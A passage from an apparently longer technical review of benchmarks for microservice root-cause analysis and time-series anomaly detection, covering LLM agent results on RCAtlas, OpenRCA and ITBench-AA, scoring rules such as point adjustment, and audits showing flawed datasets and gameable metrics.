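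*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains why many injections produce no usable case. The application may absorb the fault by retrying failed calls or starting more copies of a service. The fault may leave so little trace that even an expert could not reconstruct what happened. It may also cause a different kind of failure that no longer fits the label, as when pressure on the processor unexpectedly makes the system kill a program for lack of memory. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes a dataset with 1,430 validated failures from 9,152 injections, or 16%. Discarding the rest makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes failures that left little evidence, so accuracy in these tests is probably higher than it would be on unselected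 failures.

### Benchmarks and their scoring rules

A benchmark combines a set of cases with a rule for scoring answers. In RCAEval, an answer is a ranked list of suspected causes. In *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it is the component where the failure began, the time it started, the reason, or some combination of these. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also labels the path by which each fault spread to the visible symptom. IBM's ITBench puts agents inside live systems, while *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) adapts IBM's dataset into a test on recorded incidents.

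| Benchmark | Cases | Systems | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval | 735 | Two demonstration shops and a booking system | Ranked services or indicators |
| OpenRCA 1.0 | 335 | Telecom database, bank, online market | Component, time, reason or a combination |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | 500 | Booking system, hotel system, demonstration shop | All root causes and the path to the symptom |
| ITBench | 94 | Live computer systems | Completion of an operations task |
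| ITBench-AA | 59 | Recorded Kubernetes incidents | Smallest set of responsible components |

Xu and colleagues describe OpenRCA's failures as real-world, but they took the data from a yearly AIOps contest. Bi and colleagues, who later reused the data, attribute the faults in all their sources to injection tools, contest organisers or drills.

The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first component a method names is a true root cause. Top-3 accuracy also counts causes ranked second or third. On 90 Train Ticket failures, a version of RCD that used metrics, logs and traces ranked the right service first in 10% of cases and among the top three in 64%. Such a list could help an engineer who checks all three services, but a program that automatically restarts the first one would usually restart a healthy service.

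OpenRCA 1.0 gives a point only if every requested element is right. If a question asks for the component and the reason, an answer with the right component but the wrong reason scores zero. ITBench-AA gives zero to any answer that omits a root cause. Otherwise, the score is the share of named components that are root causes, so an agent that names both the faulty database and the checkout service that it disrupted scores 50%.

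All these rules give a wrong answer and no answer the same score of zero. Engineers would usually prefer no answer, because a wrong one leads them to investigate a healthy component.

### Language-model scores from OpenRCA to ITBench-AA

Early results on OpenRCA were poor. It has 68 gigabytes of telemetry, far more than a language model could read, so Xu and colleagues first gave the models small samples. Claude 3.5 solved 3.9% of cases from an evenly drawn sample, and 5.4% when the sample contained metrics engineers chose as useful. With RCA-Agent, which could search all the telemetry by running code, it solved 11.3%, the best result in the study.

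Those models are now more than two years old. When ITBench-AA appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The benchmark has only 59 tasks, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance.

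Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms, or even the fault-injection tool, to their lists of causes. They lose points for naming the tool, although it did in a sense cause the failure. An engineer would rarely encounter such a tool in a real outage, so some of the lost points are due to the experimental setup rather than poor diagnosis.

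The two benchmarks have different cases and rules, so the rise from 11.3% to 56.2% does not measure progress. A study that ran old and new methods on the same failures is a better guide.

### RCAtlas: 15 methods on the same 90 failures

Researchers who propose a diagnostic method often test it on data they collected themselves, against only a few alternatives. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues published a broader comparison called RCAtlas. They started from eight public datasets with 2,359 cases, including RCAEval, both versions of OpenRCA and ITBench. They screened 542 cases, accepted 348 and selected 90 that covered a wide range of systems and faults. They most often rejected cases because the period before the fault was abnormal (69 cases) or the telemetry showed no evidence of the fault (56). They also removed traces of the injection tools so that an agent could not use them to find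 the answer.

Each method received the time of the incident, a list of components and the telemetry. Bi and colleagues compared seven methods without language models, five published agents with partly fixed procedures, and three simple harnesses that left the reasoning to the model:

- In the one-call harness, a program selects the metrics, log messages and trace statistics that changed, and the model reads them all at once and answers.
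- The SQL agent lets the model write database queries on the raw telemetry.
- Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, lets the model write and run its own analysis programs.

The next table gives top-1 accuracy by type of faulty component. The language-model results are averages over GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Bi and colleagues class as mid-tier models.

| Method | Kind | All 90 | Service (59) | Pod (20) | Node (11) |
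|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Simple harness | 77% | 81% | 73% | 64% |
| SQL agent | Simple harness | 73% | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| One call | Simple harness | 65% | 73% | 53% | 50% |
| FoA | Published agent | 53% | 67% | 28% | 27% |
| RCAgent | Published agent | 49% | 59% | 28% | 33% |
| RCA-Agent | Published agent | 43% | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| DecompRCA | Published agent | 29% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
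| mABC | Published agent | 16% | 21% | 8% | 0% |
| NSigma | No language model | 39% | 34% | 55% | 36% |
| BARO | No language model | 22% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| CIRCA | No language model | 18% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| RCD | No language model | 6% | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| Random guess | | 6% | 6% | 4% | 5% |

The other three methods without language models scored between 19% and 33%. Codex and mABC each ran on only two of the three models, so their averages are not strictly comparable with the rest. The SQL agent averaged 74% on the two models that Codex used, slightly below Codex's average.

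NSigma did well when the evidence was a large rise in the faulty component's own metrics. In the 34 cases of exhausted resources, it scored 62%, nearly as high as the one-call harness with Luna (65%). In 33 cases of errors, outages, wrong settings and broken network links, where the evidence was mostly in logs, traces and event records, NSigma fell to 15%, while Codex and the SQL agent reached 67% with Luna. RCD had too little data for its statistical tests because many cases had only about 15 readings per metric before the fault.

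Stronger models raised accuracy further. Codex averaged 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol and reached 87% with GPT-6 Astra. The best single run, Codex with Sol at a high reasoning setting, ranked the root cause first in 80 of the 90 cases (88.9%).

These percentages matter to an on-call engineer because following a wrong diagnosis takes time. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20. Following the first suggestion then saves time on average if it is right more than 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%, of the time. The engineer saves an average of 18.5 minutes per incident at 77% accuracy, but loses about half a minute at NSigma's 39%. If a wrong diagnosis leads to a harmful repair that wastes an hour, the break-even accuracy rises to 67%.

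### Were fixed procedures to blame?

Bi and colleagues conclude that agents do better when the model decides what to examine instead of following fixed steps. Codex and the SQL agent beat the best published agent by 14 to 24 points on every model they shared, which is strong evidence of a difference in accuracy. The evidence that fixed steps caused it is weaker, because the agents also differ in other ways and nobody removed the fixed steps from one agent to see what changed. Among the published agents, those with more fixed steps were not consistently less accurate.

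Some of the published agents also ran under conditions their designers had not intended. FoA normally receives the fault type with the alert and uses it to choose a checklist. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed part of the answer. Without it, FoA with Luna chose a generic checklist in 69 of the 90 cases. RCA-Agent discarded any output that was too long, and so lost 16% of its analysis steps with Luna. Three of the five agents had no public code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt them from the published descriptions.

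Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Fault Localization*, an independent comparison of nine agents using the same Qwen model on 500 Train Ticket failures. Four general-purpose agents scored between 65% and 80%, while five agents built for root-cause localisation scored between 43% and 53%. RCLAgent, one of those five, scored 53%, although Zhang and colleagues had found it about 7.5% more accurate than the next-best method in their own tests.

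*EviRCA* (2026) argues that free exploration forces a model through large amounts of raw telemetry and makes the results costly and unstable. It instead uses a fixed program to extract the evidence and a language model only for the final reasoning. RCAtlas did not include EviRCA because it needs a hand-written adapter for every system. The one-call harness divides the work similarly, and with Luna it was less accurate than the SQL agent and more expensive, at 5.2 cents per case against 1.1. Free exploration therefore does not make every agent more expensive, though the repeated runs give some support to the concern about stability.

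Agents that are free to investigate can also use specialist knowledge. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, which adds lessons from past incidents to a general agent. It reached 59.0% top-1 accuracy, a 63% relative improvement over the same agent without those lessons, which implies a baseline of about 36%. A company with many well-documented incidents might gain a lot from this, but a new service would have few lessons to add.

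### The inventory service that fell silent

One RCAtlas case shows how a method can miss a fault that produces no errors at its source. In a demonstration shop, the front page calls a cart service, which calls an inventory service to check stock. In Kubernetes, programs reach a service through a shared address that forwards calls to the service's pods. The injected fault left the inventory service's address with no pods behind it, so the system refused every call from the cart service.

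The inventory service had been receiving about 1,450 requests a minute. It handled 109 in the first 30 seconds of the incident and then none, so it recorded no errors after that. But the cart service's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and its logs filled with connection-refused messages from its calls to inventory.

All the language-model methods in this case used Luna. The one-call harness gave it 136 pieces of evidence, including a log template whose count in one cart pod had risen from 43 to 609. In all three runs, the model cited that template and correctly named inventory as the root cause.

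The SQL agent first counted failed calls and found that the cart service was failing. It searched the logs and found 1,291 lines about refused connections to the inventory service. It then confirmed that inventory's requests had stopped, checked inventory's own logs and its place in the system, and gave the right answer after 31 steps. Codex needed seven commands. It compared every metric before and during the incident, then examined the logs around the moment of failure. The logs showed that inventory was working until 01:59:22 and that the cart's calls were failing one second later.

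FoA selected a checklist with no step for reading logs and identified the cart as the root cause. mABC traced calls down from the front page, starting at 02:03. Inventory was no longer receiving calls by then, so it was not among the services to inspect, and mABC also stopped at the cart. The versions of NSigma and BARO that favour increases ranked inventory's drop in requests 372nd out of 373 metrics.

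An engineer who trusted the wrong answer might restart the cart, which would change nothing because inventory's address would still lead nowhere. This one case makes FoA look worse than it was on similar data. Across the 12 cases from the same dataset, FoA averaged 72% and Codex 67%.

### Repeated runs, time and cost

A language-model agent can give different answers to the same question. Three runs of Codex with Luna on the 90 cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%. This 14-point spread is larger than the gap between many of the methods compared, so a single run with a weak model is a poor basis for choosing a method.

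Sol's results were much more consistent than Luna's. Its three Codex runs scored between 86.7% and 87.8%, and its SQL agent runs between 81.1% and 85.6%. Across the two harnesses, Luna solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not others, while Sol did so for only 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna. Most of Sol's advantage therefore came from consistently solving cases that Luna solved only some of the time. Operators with a weak model could run it twice and treat disagreement as a warning, although two runs can agree on a wrong answer.

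The next table shows some of the trade-offs. Times exclude delays caused by the network.

| Model and harness | Top-1 accuracy | Time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 69% | 69 seconds | $0.009 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 86% | 574 seconds | $0.055 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, SQL agent | 86% | 45 seconds | $0.083 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort, Codex | 89% | 277 seconds | $0.26 |
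| GPT-6 Astra at high effort, Codex | 87% | 216 seconds | $1.32 |

During an outage, the difference between 45 seconds and almost ten minutes probably matters far more than a few cents. Sol's most accurate run cost an extra 18 cents, which would be trivial if the gain in accuracy were real, but 89% and 86% differ by only three cases, and the more accurate run took nearly four minutes longer. More reasoning effort generally helped little. It multiplied the time by 1.5 to 7, and mostly led the models to query more components without changing their answers.

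Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest current models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable, so 88.9% is not the limit of what agents can do. Some of the remaining errors may come from the data. A better model might still fail in three cases where the evidence was faint, the faulty machine had no clear metric, or another machine had an unlabelled burst of activity.

### Right component, wrong explanation

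A lucky guess also counts as fully correct under top-1 accuracy. Lu and colleagues therefore examined how agents reached their answers in 5,000 runs. Nine agents were each tested on 500 failures, and one of them was tested again with a second model. For every failure, the researchers mapped the services that the fault had affected and the links along which it had spread, then compared this map with the one each agent reported.

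Suppose a fault spreads from a database to checkout, and from checkout to the front page. An agent reports all three services but links the database directly to both checkout and the front page. Only one of its two links is correct, so its F1 score is 1 for services and 0.5 for links. Among runs that named the correct root cause, no agent averaged more than 0.83 for services or 0.67 for links. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the best-studied agent, ThinkDepth.ai, raised top-1 accuracy from 79% to 90% but left the score for links almost unchanged.

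With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai had more difficulty finding causes further from the visible symptom. It found 86% of those two links away but only 57% of those five links away. With Sonnet, it found about 86% or more at every distance. The five-link result is uncertain because that group appears, from the published percentages, to contain only 21 cases.

Two researchers also classified the mistakes in all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs. The next table shows the share of those runs with each of six common mistakes. A run could have several.

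| Mistake | Sonnet (50 runs) | Qwen (104 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Confused the caller's side of a fault with the called service's | 86% | 62% |
| Claimed a link between services without testing it | 54% | 68% |
| Blamed the loudest symptom | 42% | 33% |
| Did not check the resources of a named component | 34% | 64% |
| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Did not compare with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |

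Sonnet more often misread evidence it had, while Qwen more often failed to collect the evidence. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones, by up to 11 steps on average, so an agent still searching after many steps may be more likely to fail.

DiagGuard, an add-on built by Lu and colleagues, can reduce some of these mistakes. It gives an agent an overview of the available data and makes it check its reasoning before and after the investigation. Top-1 accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset they tried, by between 3.5 points (two cases out of 57) and 35.1 points. The best evidence comes from a test with 400 failures and five repeats, in which average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5% and the cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents. DiagGuard did not reduce confusion between the two sides of a call, because more evidence does not help an agent that misreads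 its direction.

Fang and colleagues built the causal chain into the benchmark itself. Because they knew which component they had broken, they could follow the effects forward from it and verify each step, which is easier than working backwards from a symptom. They tested 11 models on the 500 failures in OpenRCA 2.0 and scored the answers by three standards:

| Requirement | Average share of cases |
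|---|---|
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
| A correct service with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |
| Exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |

In about one in five cases where the agent named a correct service, it had no verified explanation of how that service caused the symptom. The much larger drop to 20.7% comes from answers that missed a root cause or included a component that was not one. A correct service may be enough for an engineer who wants a place to start, but a program that repairs every listed component needs a list of all the root causes and nothing else.

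A correct diagnosis reached without the expected steps is not always a lucky guess, since there can be more than one valid way to reach it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can deny credit for an unusual but sound investigation. But *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examines three runs in which the agent correctly identified the component and the fault without collecting any of the evidence the benchmark required. In other runs, agents confirmed that the network connection was working but did not check the gateway or its settings.

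Similar mistakes appear in other studies. Riddell (2026) ran six models through 48,000 simulated failures and identified 16 types of reasoning error. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* examined 310 ITBench runs and found an average of 2.6 types of failure per run for Gemini 3 Flash. When a run has several types of failure, fixing one may not be enough to produce a correct diagnosis.

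### What injected faults leave out

Most of these experiments inject one fault at a time. Of the 90 cases in RCAtlas, 87 have a single labelled root cause, and RCLAgent's design assumes exactly one. Cai and colleagues note that in production, several causes may coincide, a problem may come and go, or damage may build up over a long time.

Changes made by people are also hard to reproduce. One of Cai and colleagues' datasets covers some of the results of human error, with 21 faulty code releases and 18 wrong network settings among its 400 cases. It does not reproduce the circumstances, such as an engineer who changes a setting to fix one problem and causes another, or several teams who respond to the same outage at once and alter the telemetry during the diagnosis.

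Researchers also clean the data before giving them to an agent. Cai and colleagues matched the names of components across metrics, logs and traces, which an agent in a real company might have to do itself. Bi and colleagues rejected 38 cases with incomplete data and 14 in which the faulty component or its data were missing. Excluding such cases makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it makes the results less informative about outages that also disable the monitoring. If one outage in ten left no usable evidence, an agent that failed on all of those and was 88.9% accurate on the rest would be 80% accurate overall. The agents in RCAtlas were also given the time of the incident, so a late or false alarm could not mislead them.

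The test applications are small. Cai and colleagues used shop applications with about a dozen services, while a production system can have hundreds or thousands, spread over several regions. With more services, more healthy components show unusual readings at the time of a fault, and the path from cause to symptom is often longer.

Finally, researchers can inject only the faults they think of. RCAEval has 11 fault types, and Cai and colleagues' two datasets have 18 and 28. High accuracy on these faults is weak evidence that a method will work on unlisted ones, and on-call engineers are also unlikely to have a prepared procedure for those.

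## Audits of the datasets and scores

Researchers compare monitors mainly on a few public datasets, so a flaw in one dataset or scoring rule can distort the results of many papers. Several groups have audited these datasets and scoring rules, first for detection and more recently for root-cause localisation.

### How servers and spacecraft came to share a test

Designers of a new detector often score it on the same three datasets, whether they built it for servers or for spacecraft. SMD, the Server Machine Dataset, contains metrics from 28 servers. The other two are the NASA data that Hundman and colleagues published in 2018: SMAP, from the satellite, and MSL, from Curiosity (its mission is called Mars Science Laboratory). Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, give these figures:

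| | SMD | SMAP | MSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per time step | 38 | 25 | 55 |
| Test points marked as anomalous | 4.2% | 12.8% | 10.5% |

The three datasets differ more than the table shows. In SMD, all 38 numbers at each step are metrics from one machine, and a monitor can compare them with each other. In the NASA data, only one number per step is a measurement and the other 24 or 54 mark commands, so a method that learns relationships between channels has almost none to learn. Some users of the data seem unaware of this. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list 25 and 55 "sensors". They also describe SMAP as containing telemetry from the Mars rover, but its telemetry comes from an Earth satellite.

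Haowen Xu and colleagues introduced the usual scoring rule, point adjustment, in a 2018 paper on monitoring the metrics of web applications. Hundman and colleagues instead counted each anomaly and each false alarm once, but later researchers applied point adjustment to the NASA data, and it became a routine step in scoring detectors.

### Four alleged flaws

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined four popular collections, including SMD and the NASA data. They allege that most of the series have at least one of four flaws.

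Wu and Keogh's first criticism is triviality. They call a problem trivial if a single line of basic code can solve it. In a collection from Yahoo, such lines solved 316 of 367 series. They chose the best settings for each series using its labels, so the lines are not working monitors, but the result shows how plainly the anomalies stand out. In about half of the NASA cases, the anomalous values differ from the rest by orders of magnitude. In others, a changing signal suddenly freezes, and a rule that flags three equal values in a row would detect the freeze. Wu and Keogh judge perhaps 10% of the NASA cases to be mildly challenging.

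A frozen signal can stay within its limits, so a fixed-limit alarm would miss it. Hundman and colleagues were probably right that limits could catch few of their contextual anomalies, but this doesn't show that a neural network is needed to catch them.

The second flaw is unrealistically high anomaly density. In the NASA channels D-2, M-1 and M-2, a single marked anomaly fills more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen other channels it fills at least a third. The density is so high because Hundman and colleagues extracted short stretches of data around known incidents, which also makes their precision figures too high.

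The third flaw is wrong labels. On Curiosity's channel G-1, the signal freezes three times in essentially the same way, but only one of the freezes is labelled. A detector that found all three would be scored as having one correct detection and two false alarms, a precision of 33%, while one that found only the labelled freeze would get a perfect score.

Wu and Keogh found no explanation in the accompanying reports, but they concede that the people who labelled the data may have had other information. Two of the three freezes could have been planned, like most of the unreported outliers that ESA's engineers reviewed. But even if the G-1 labels are right, the test is unfair to a detector that lacks the information to tell the freezes apart.

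The fourth is run-to-failure bias. Many machines stop recording when they fail, so anomalies cluster near the end of a series, and a program that always flagged the last point would do well. Wu and Keogh demonstrate this with Yahoo's data and say that it also affects NASA's. Their claim about NASA's data looks weaker, because the test periods normally continue for two days after the main anomaly.

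They advise abandoning all four collections and discounting papers that rely on them. They offer a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has one anomaly per series. ESA's benchmark, which has long records and labels reviewed by engineers, is another response to these flaws.

### Point adjustment

Under point adjustment, if a detector flags any point inside a marked anomaly, the scorer treats the whole anomaly as flagged. As with ESA's overlap rule, the reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look. This is a problem when the scorer then calculates precision and recall point by point, because a single lucky hit can count as hundreds of correct detections, while each false alarm still counts as one error.

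Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including one anomaly of 500 points, and a program raises alarms at random on 1% of points. On average, 5 alarms fall inside the anomaly and 95 outside. Precision is 5 / 100, or 5%, recall is 5 / 500, or 1%, and the F1 score is about 0.02. The chance that at least one alarm hits the anomaly is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If one does, the adjustment counts all 500 points in the anomaly as correct, while the number of false alarms stays at 95. Precision rises to 500 / 595, or 84%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.91.

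Compare a detector with real skill, which flags half of the anomaly and 200 normal points:

| | F1 before adjustment | F1 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms on 1% of points | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Detector with real skill | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The random program ranks first under point adjustment. If each point is a minute, the series lasts a week, and the program would give an engineer about 95 false alarms from this one channel. Counting each separate alarm once, as Hundman and colleagues did, would put its precision at about 1%.

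The effect depends on how long the anomalies last. If the same 500 anomalous points formed 100 separate anomalies of five points each, random alarms would hit only about 5% of them, and the adjusted F1 would be about 0.08. But Kim and colleagues note that anomalies in the usual datasets mostly last between 100 and 5,000 points. They prove that random scores can then achieve an F1 close to 1, and in their experiments random scores beat most of the published methods they compared.

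They also found that a neural network with random weights did about as well as trained ones, even without point adjustment. Such a network's output is close to zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the reading, which is enough to flag a sudden jump in a sensor's value.

### Simple methods on the same data

Sarfraz and colleagues compared published deep-learning detectors with much simpler methods. The table gives their F1 scores on the NASA data. The last row gives the score for a program that flags every point, calculated from the share of points that are anomalous.

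| Method | SMAP, adjusted | SMAP, unadjusted | MSL, adjusted | MSL, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.811 | 0.387 | 0.843 | 0.426 |
| Distance to nearest normal point | 0.818 | 0.352 | 0.912 | 0.404 |
| DAGMM (deep) | 0.712 | 0.333 | 0.701 | 0.199 |
| GDN (deep) | 0.708 | 0.252 | 0.903 | 0.217 |
| USAD (deep) | 0.818 | 0.228 | 0.927 | 0.211 |
| OmniAnomaly (deep) | 0.805 | 0.227 | 0.899 | 0.207 |
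| Random alarms | 0.961 | 0.227 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| Flagging every point | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

With adjustment, random alarms beat every other method on both datasets. Without it, PCA comes first, and on SMAP two of the four deep models score at most 0.001 higher than a program that flags every point.

The size of PCA's lead on the NASA data is uncertain. Sarfraz and colleagues averaged the simple methods' scores over separate channels, but took the deep models' scores from Kim and colleagues, who may have combined the channels differently. The SMD comparison is fairer because Sarfraz and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. PCA again scored highest, at 0.572, but the best deep model, GDN, was close at 0.526. All these scores use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator could not know in advance.

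In a further experiment on data from two water-treatment test plants, Sarfraz and colleagues trained simple linear models to imitate the outputs of five neural networks. The linear models detected anomalies almost as well as the networks, and sometimes better, so anything the networks had learned beyond what the linear models could imitate was of little use for finding the labelled anomalies. This agrees with ESA's full Mission 2 test, where a simple limit beat both neural networks. These datasets contain few anomalies that are hard to find, so it remains unclear whether deep models would do better on those.

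### Do the replacement scores work?

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting an anomaly only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. With K at 20, the random program in the example would keep its F1 of 0.02, because it flags only about 1% of the anomaly. They kept some adjustment because labels often cover a whole period in which some readings look normal, and even a good detector would miss those. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant that gives credit only if an alarm comes within the first few time steps of the anomaly, so random guesses are less likely to earn credit.

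In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (July 2026) tested whether detectors with no skill, such as random noise, could game such replacement scores. Lyu counted how often these detectors reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors, and called a score "gameable" if this happened on at least a quarter of the series. With a single honest run, none of the replacement scores was gameable on any of the six benchmarks. On the UCR archive, a random detector reached the 90% threshold on at most 11% of series.

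The results changed when Lyu ran unskilled detectors 41 times and kept only the best result:

| Score | UCR, one run | UCR, best of 41 | SMD, best of 41 | SMAP, best of 41 | MSL, best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% | 7% | 85% | 77% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% | 0% | 42% | 41% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Adjustment only above 20% | 1% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 14% |

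Affiliation F1 rewards alarms for being close to an anomaly in time, and a random detector typically scores 0.68 on it. ROC scores measure how often anomalous points get higher scores than normal points. If a series has only one anomaly, a random curve only has to be high in one place, which will happen with enough attempts. Precision-recall (PR) scores are much harder to raise by luck, because when only 0.34% of points are anomalous, almost all random alarms are false. However, even PR scores could be gamed on the NAB benchmark after 41 attempts.

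Lyu calls this kind of selective reporting common in machine learning but does not measure how many anomaly detection papers contain it. The evidence therefore supports the newer scores when researchers report a single run, and is a reason to ask how many runs they made.

### Root-cause benchmarks that simple rules can solve

Audits of root-cause localisation began later and found similar problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* introduced SimpleRCA, a deliberately crude method for testing the benchmarks. SimpleRCA raises an alert when a metric exceeds a limit based on its history, when a service's slowest calls take much longer than usual (for example, three times as long), or when a service's logs contain too many words such as "ERROR". It then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause.

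In the web shop with the full disk, SimpleRCA would probably blame checkout, whose metrics, traces and logs would all raise alerts. On public benchmarks, it did well:

| Dataset | Published method | Its top-1 accuracy | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval RE2, Online Boutique | BARO | 14% | 47% |
| RCAEval RE2, Sock Shop | BARO | 14% | 24% |
| RCAEval RE2, Train Ticket | BARO | 67% | 80% |
| RCAEval RE3, Online Boutique | BARO | 0% | 30% |
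| RCAEval RE3, Sock Shop | BARO | 0% | 83% |
| RCAEval RE3, Train Ticket | BARO | 50% | 83% |
| Nezha, Train Ticket | Nezha | 87% | 93% |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 93% | 91% |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | Eadro | 99% | 81% |
| Eadro, social network | Eadro | 97% | 83% |
| AIOps 2021 | ART | 72% | 63% |

SimpleRCA won seven of the eleven comparisons, but six of those wins were against BARO, which uses only metrics. RE3 consists mostly of code faults that show up in logs, so BARO was unlikely to do well on it. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) found that BARO also had a problem on RE2, where it ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 Online Boutique cases, whatever the real fault was. SimpleRCA and BARO both ranked the right service in their top three in 93% of those 90 cases. Against methods that use more than metrics, SimpleRCA won once and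 lost four times. The two largest losses were to Eadro, whose training and test cases closely resembled each other.

An examination of 737 cases provides better evidence that the benchmarks are too easy. In 68%, only the deliberately broken service had pronounced symptoms, so there were no misleading symptoms to rule out. In another 18%, no service had pronounced symptoms, so those cases may be impossible to solve. Only 14% had stronger symptoms in a healthy service than in the faulty one, as in the web shop. The same researchers built a harder benchmark of 1,430 validated failures, on which 11 published methods averaged 21% top-1 accuracy and the best reached 37%.

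### Five suspects per application

Many recent methods give a neural network a graph of the services, on the theory that faults spread along its links. In September 2026, Buljić tested this in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* by training one network with and without the single term that lets a service's score depend on its neighbours. The test used 375 failures from RE1, the part of RCAEval that contains only metrics, and measured performance with Avg@5, the average of top-1 through top-5 accuracy.

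| Method | Applications seen in training | New application |
|---|---|---|
| Network with graph | 0.867 | 0.613 |
| Same network without neighbours | 0.862 | 0.512 |
| Simpler network without graph | 0.864 | 0.671 |
| Largest deviation from normal | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Past culprits only, no telemetry | 0.488 | 0.192 |
| Random order | 0.137 | 0.146 |

The graph made almost no difference on familiar applications. RE1 contains no map of the services, so Buljić had to infer the links from correlations, and a poor graph might explain the result. A second test on 90 RE2 cases used the real placement of services on machines and again showed no benefit, but nearly every method there was already more than 96% accurate. Both tests used only one kind of graph network, so other designs might do better.

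A more basic defect is that RE1's faults were injected into only five services in each application, although the telemetry covers between 12 and 70. A program that memorises those five names and reads no telemetry ranks the faulty service in its top five in 99.7% of cases. A trained method can learn the same shortcut, which may partly explain why the networks did so much worse on a new application while the simple deviation rule did no worse. The test covered only three applications, too few to establish whether the shortcut contributed.

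Buljić also reports an error in an early analysis, which drew a new random sample of test cases for each repetition, so any two samples shared 32% of their cases. That analysis showed an apparently significant advantage (p = 0.031). The advantage disappeared when Buljić divided the cases into six groups with no overlap (p = 0.844).

### The software that produces the scores

A benchmark's software can also change the ranking of methods without any error message. Hu and colleagues ran 16 methods on three families of benchmarks and checked how each score was produced. For two of its applications, RCAEval includes both a raw table of metrics and a shorter one. Its documentation matches the shorter table, but its program reads the raw one. On Sock Shop, CIRCA beats RCD by 32 percentage points with the shorter table and loses by 10 points with the raw one.

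Hu and colleagues also found methods that had failed but still returned a full list of suspected causes. After an update to a software library, CausalRCA listed the metrics in the order of the input file. The tables for 50 of the 125 Online Boutique cases had a duplicated column name, which made CIRCA do the same in 49 of those cases. Removing the duplicate raised CIRCA's accuracy on the 50 cases from 22% to 82%. Other researchers can rarely catch such errors from a publication, because none of the 21 papers whose releases Hu and colleagues could check provided every method's answer to every case.

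### Which comparisons survive

Rankings of detectors based only on point-adjusted F1 are unreliable, because random alarms can come first. In the unadjusted results, none of the deep models in these comparisons beat PCA on SMD, SMAP or MSL. Hundman and colleagues' comparison of their method with and without pruning is still partly valid, because they used the same forecasts for both and did not adjust the scores. But if the labels omit real anomalies, some of the 81 "false" alarms that pruning removed may have been correct.

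Hu and colleagues found that the size of one root-cause method's average lead over another is not very informative without its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across systems. Suppose method A leads method B by 10, 12 and 14 points on three systems, and method C leads method D by 40, 0 and −4. Both average leads are 12 points, but the spreads are 2 and 24. Among published methods, 14 of the 15 average leads larger than their spread held on every system in the benchmark, while six of the eight that were smaller than their spread reversed on at least one system.

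A method that leads on every system in one dataset may still lose in another. In RE1, BARO beat four other published methods on all three applications. In RE2, which covers the same applications but records more kinds of metric, CIRCA beat BARO by 71 points on Sock Shop. Of the 18 comparisons that Hu and colleagues could repeat on RE2, 12 kept the same winner. They also could not use the spread to predict which choices would fail on a system left out of the calculation. An engineer choosing a method for a new service would still have to test it on that service, preferably against a simple rule.

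These audits mostly concern older methods, not language-model agents. The finding that general-purpose agents outperform specialised ones is better supported than most of the rankings above, because it appeared both in RCAtlas, which screened its cases for several of these defects, and in a separate test by Lu and colleagues.

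## Monitors in use at mission control

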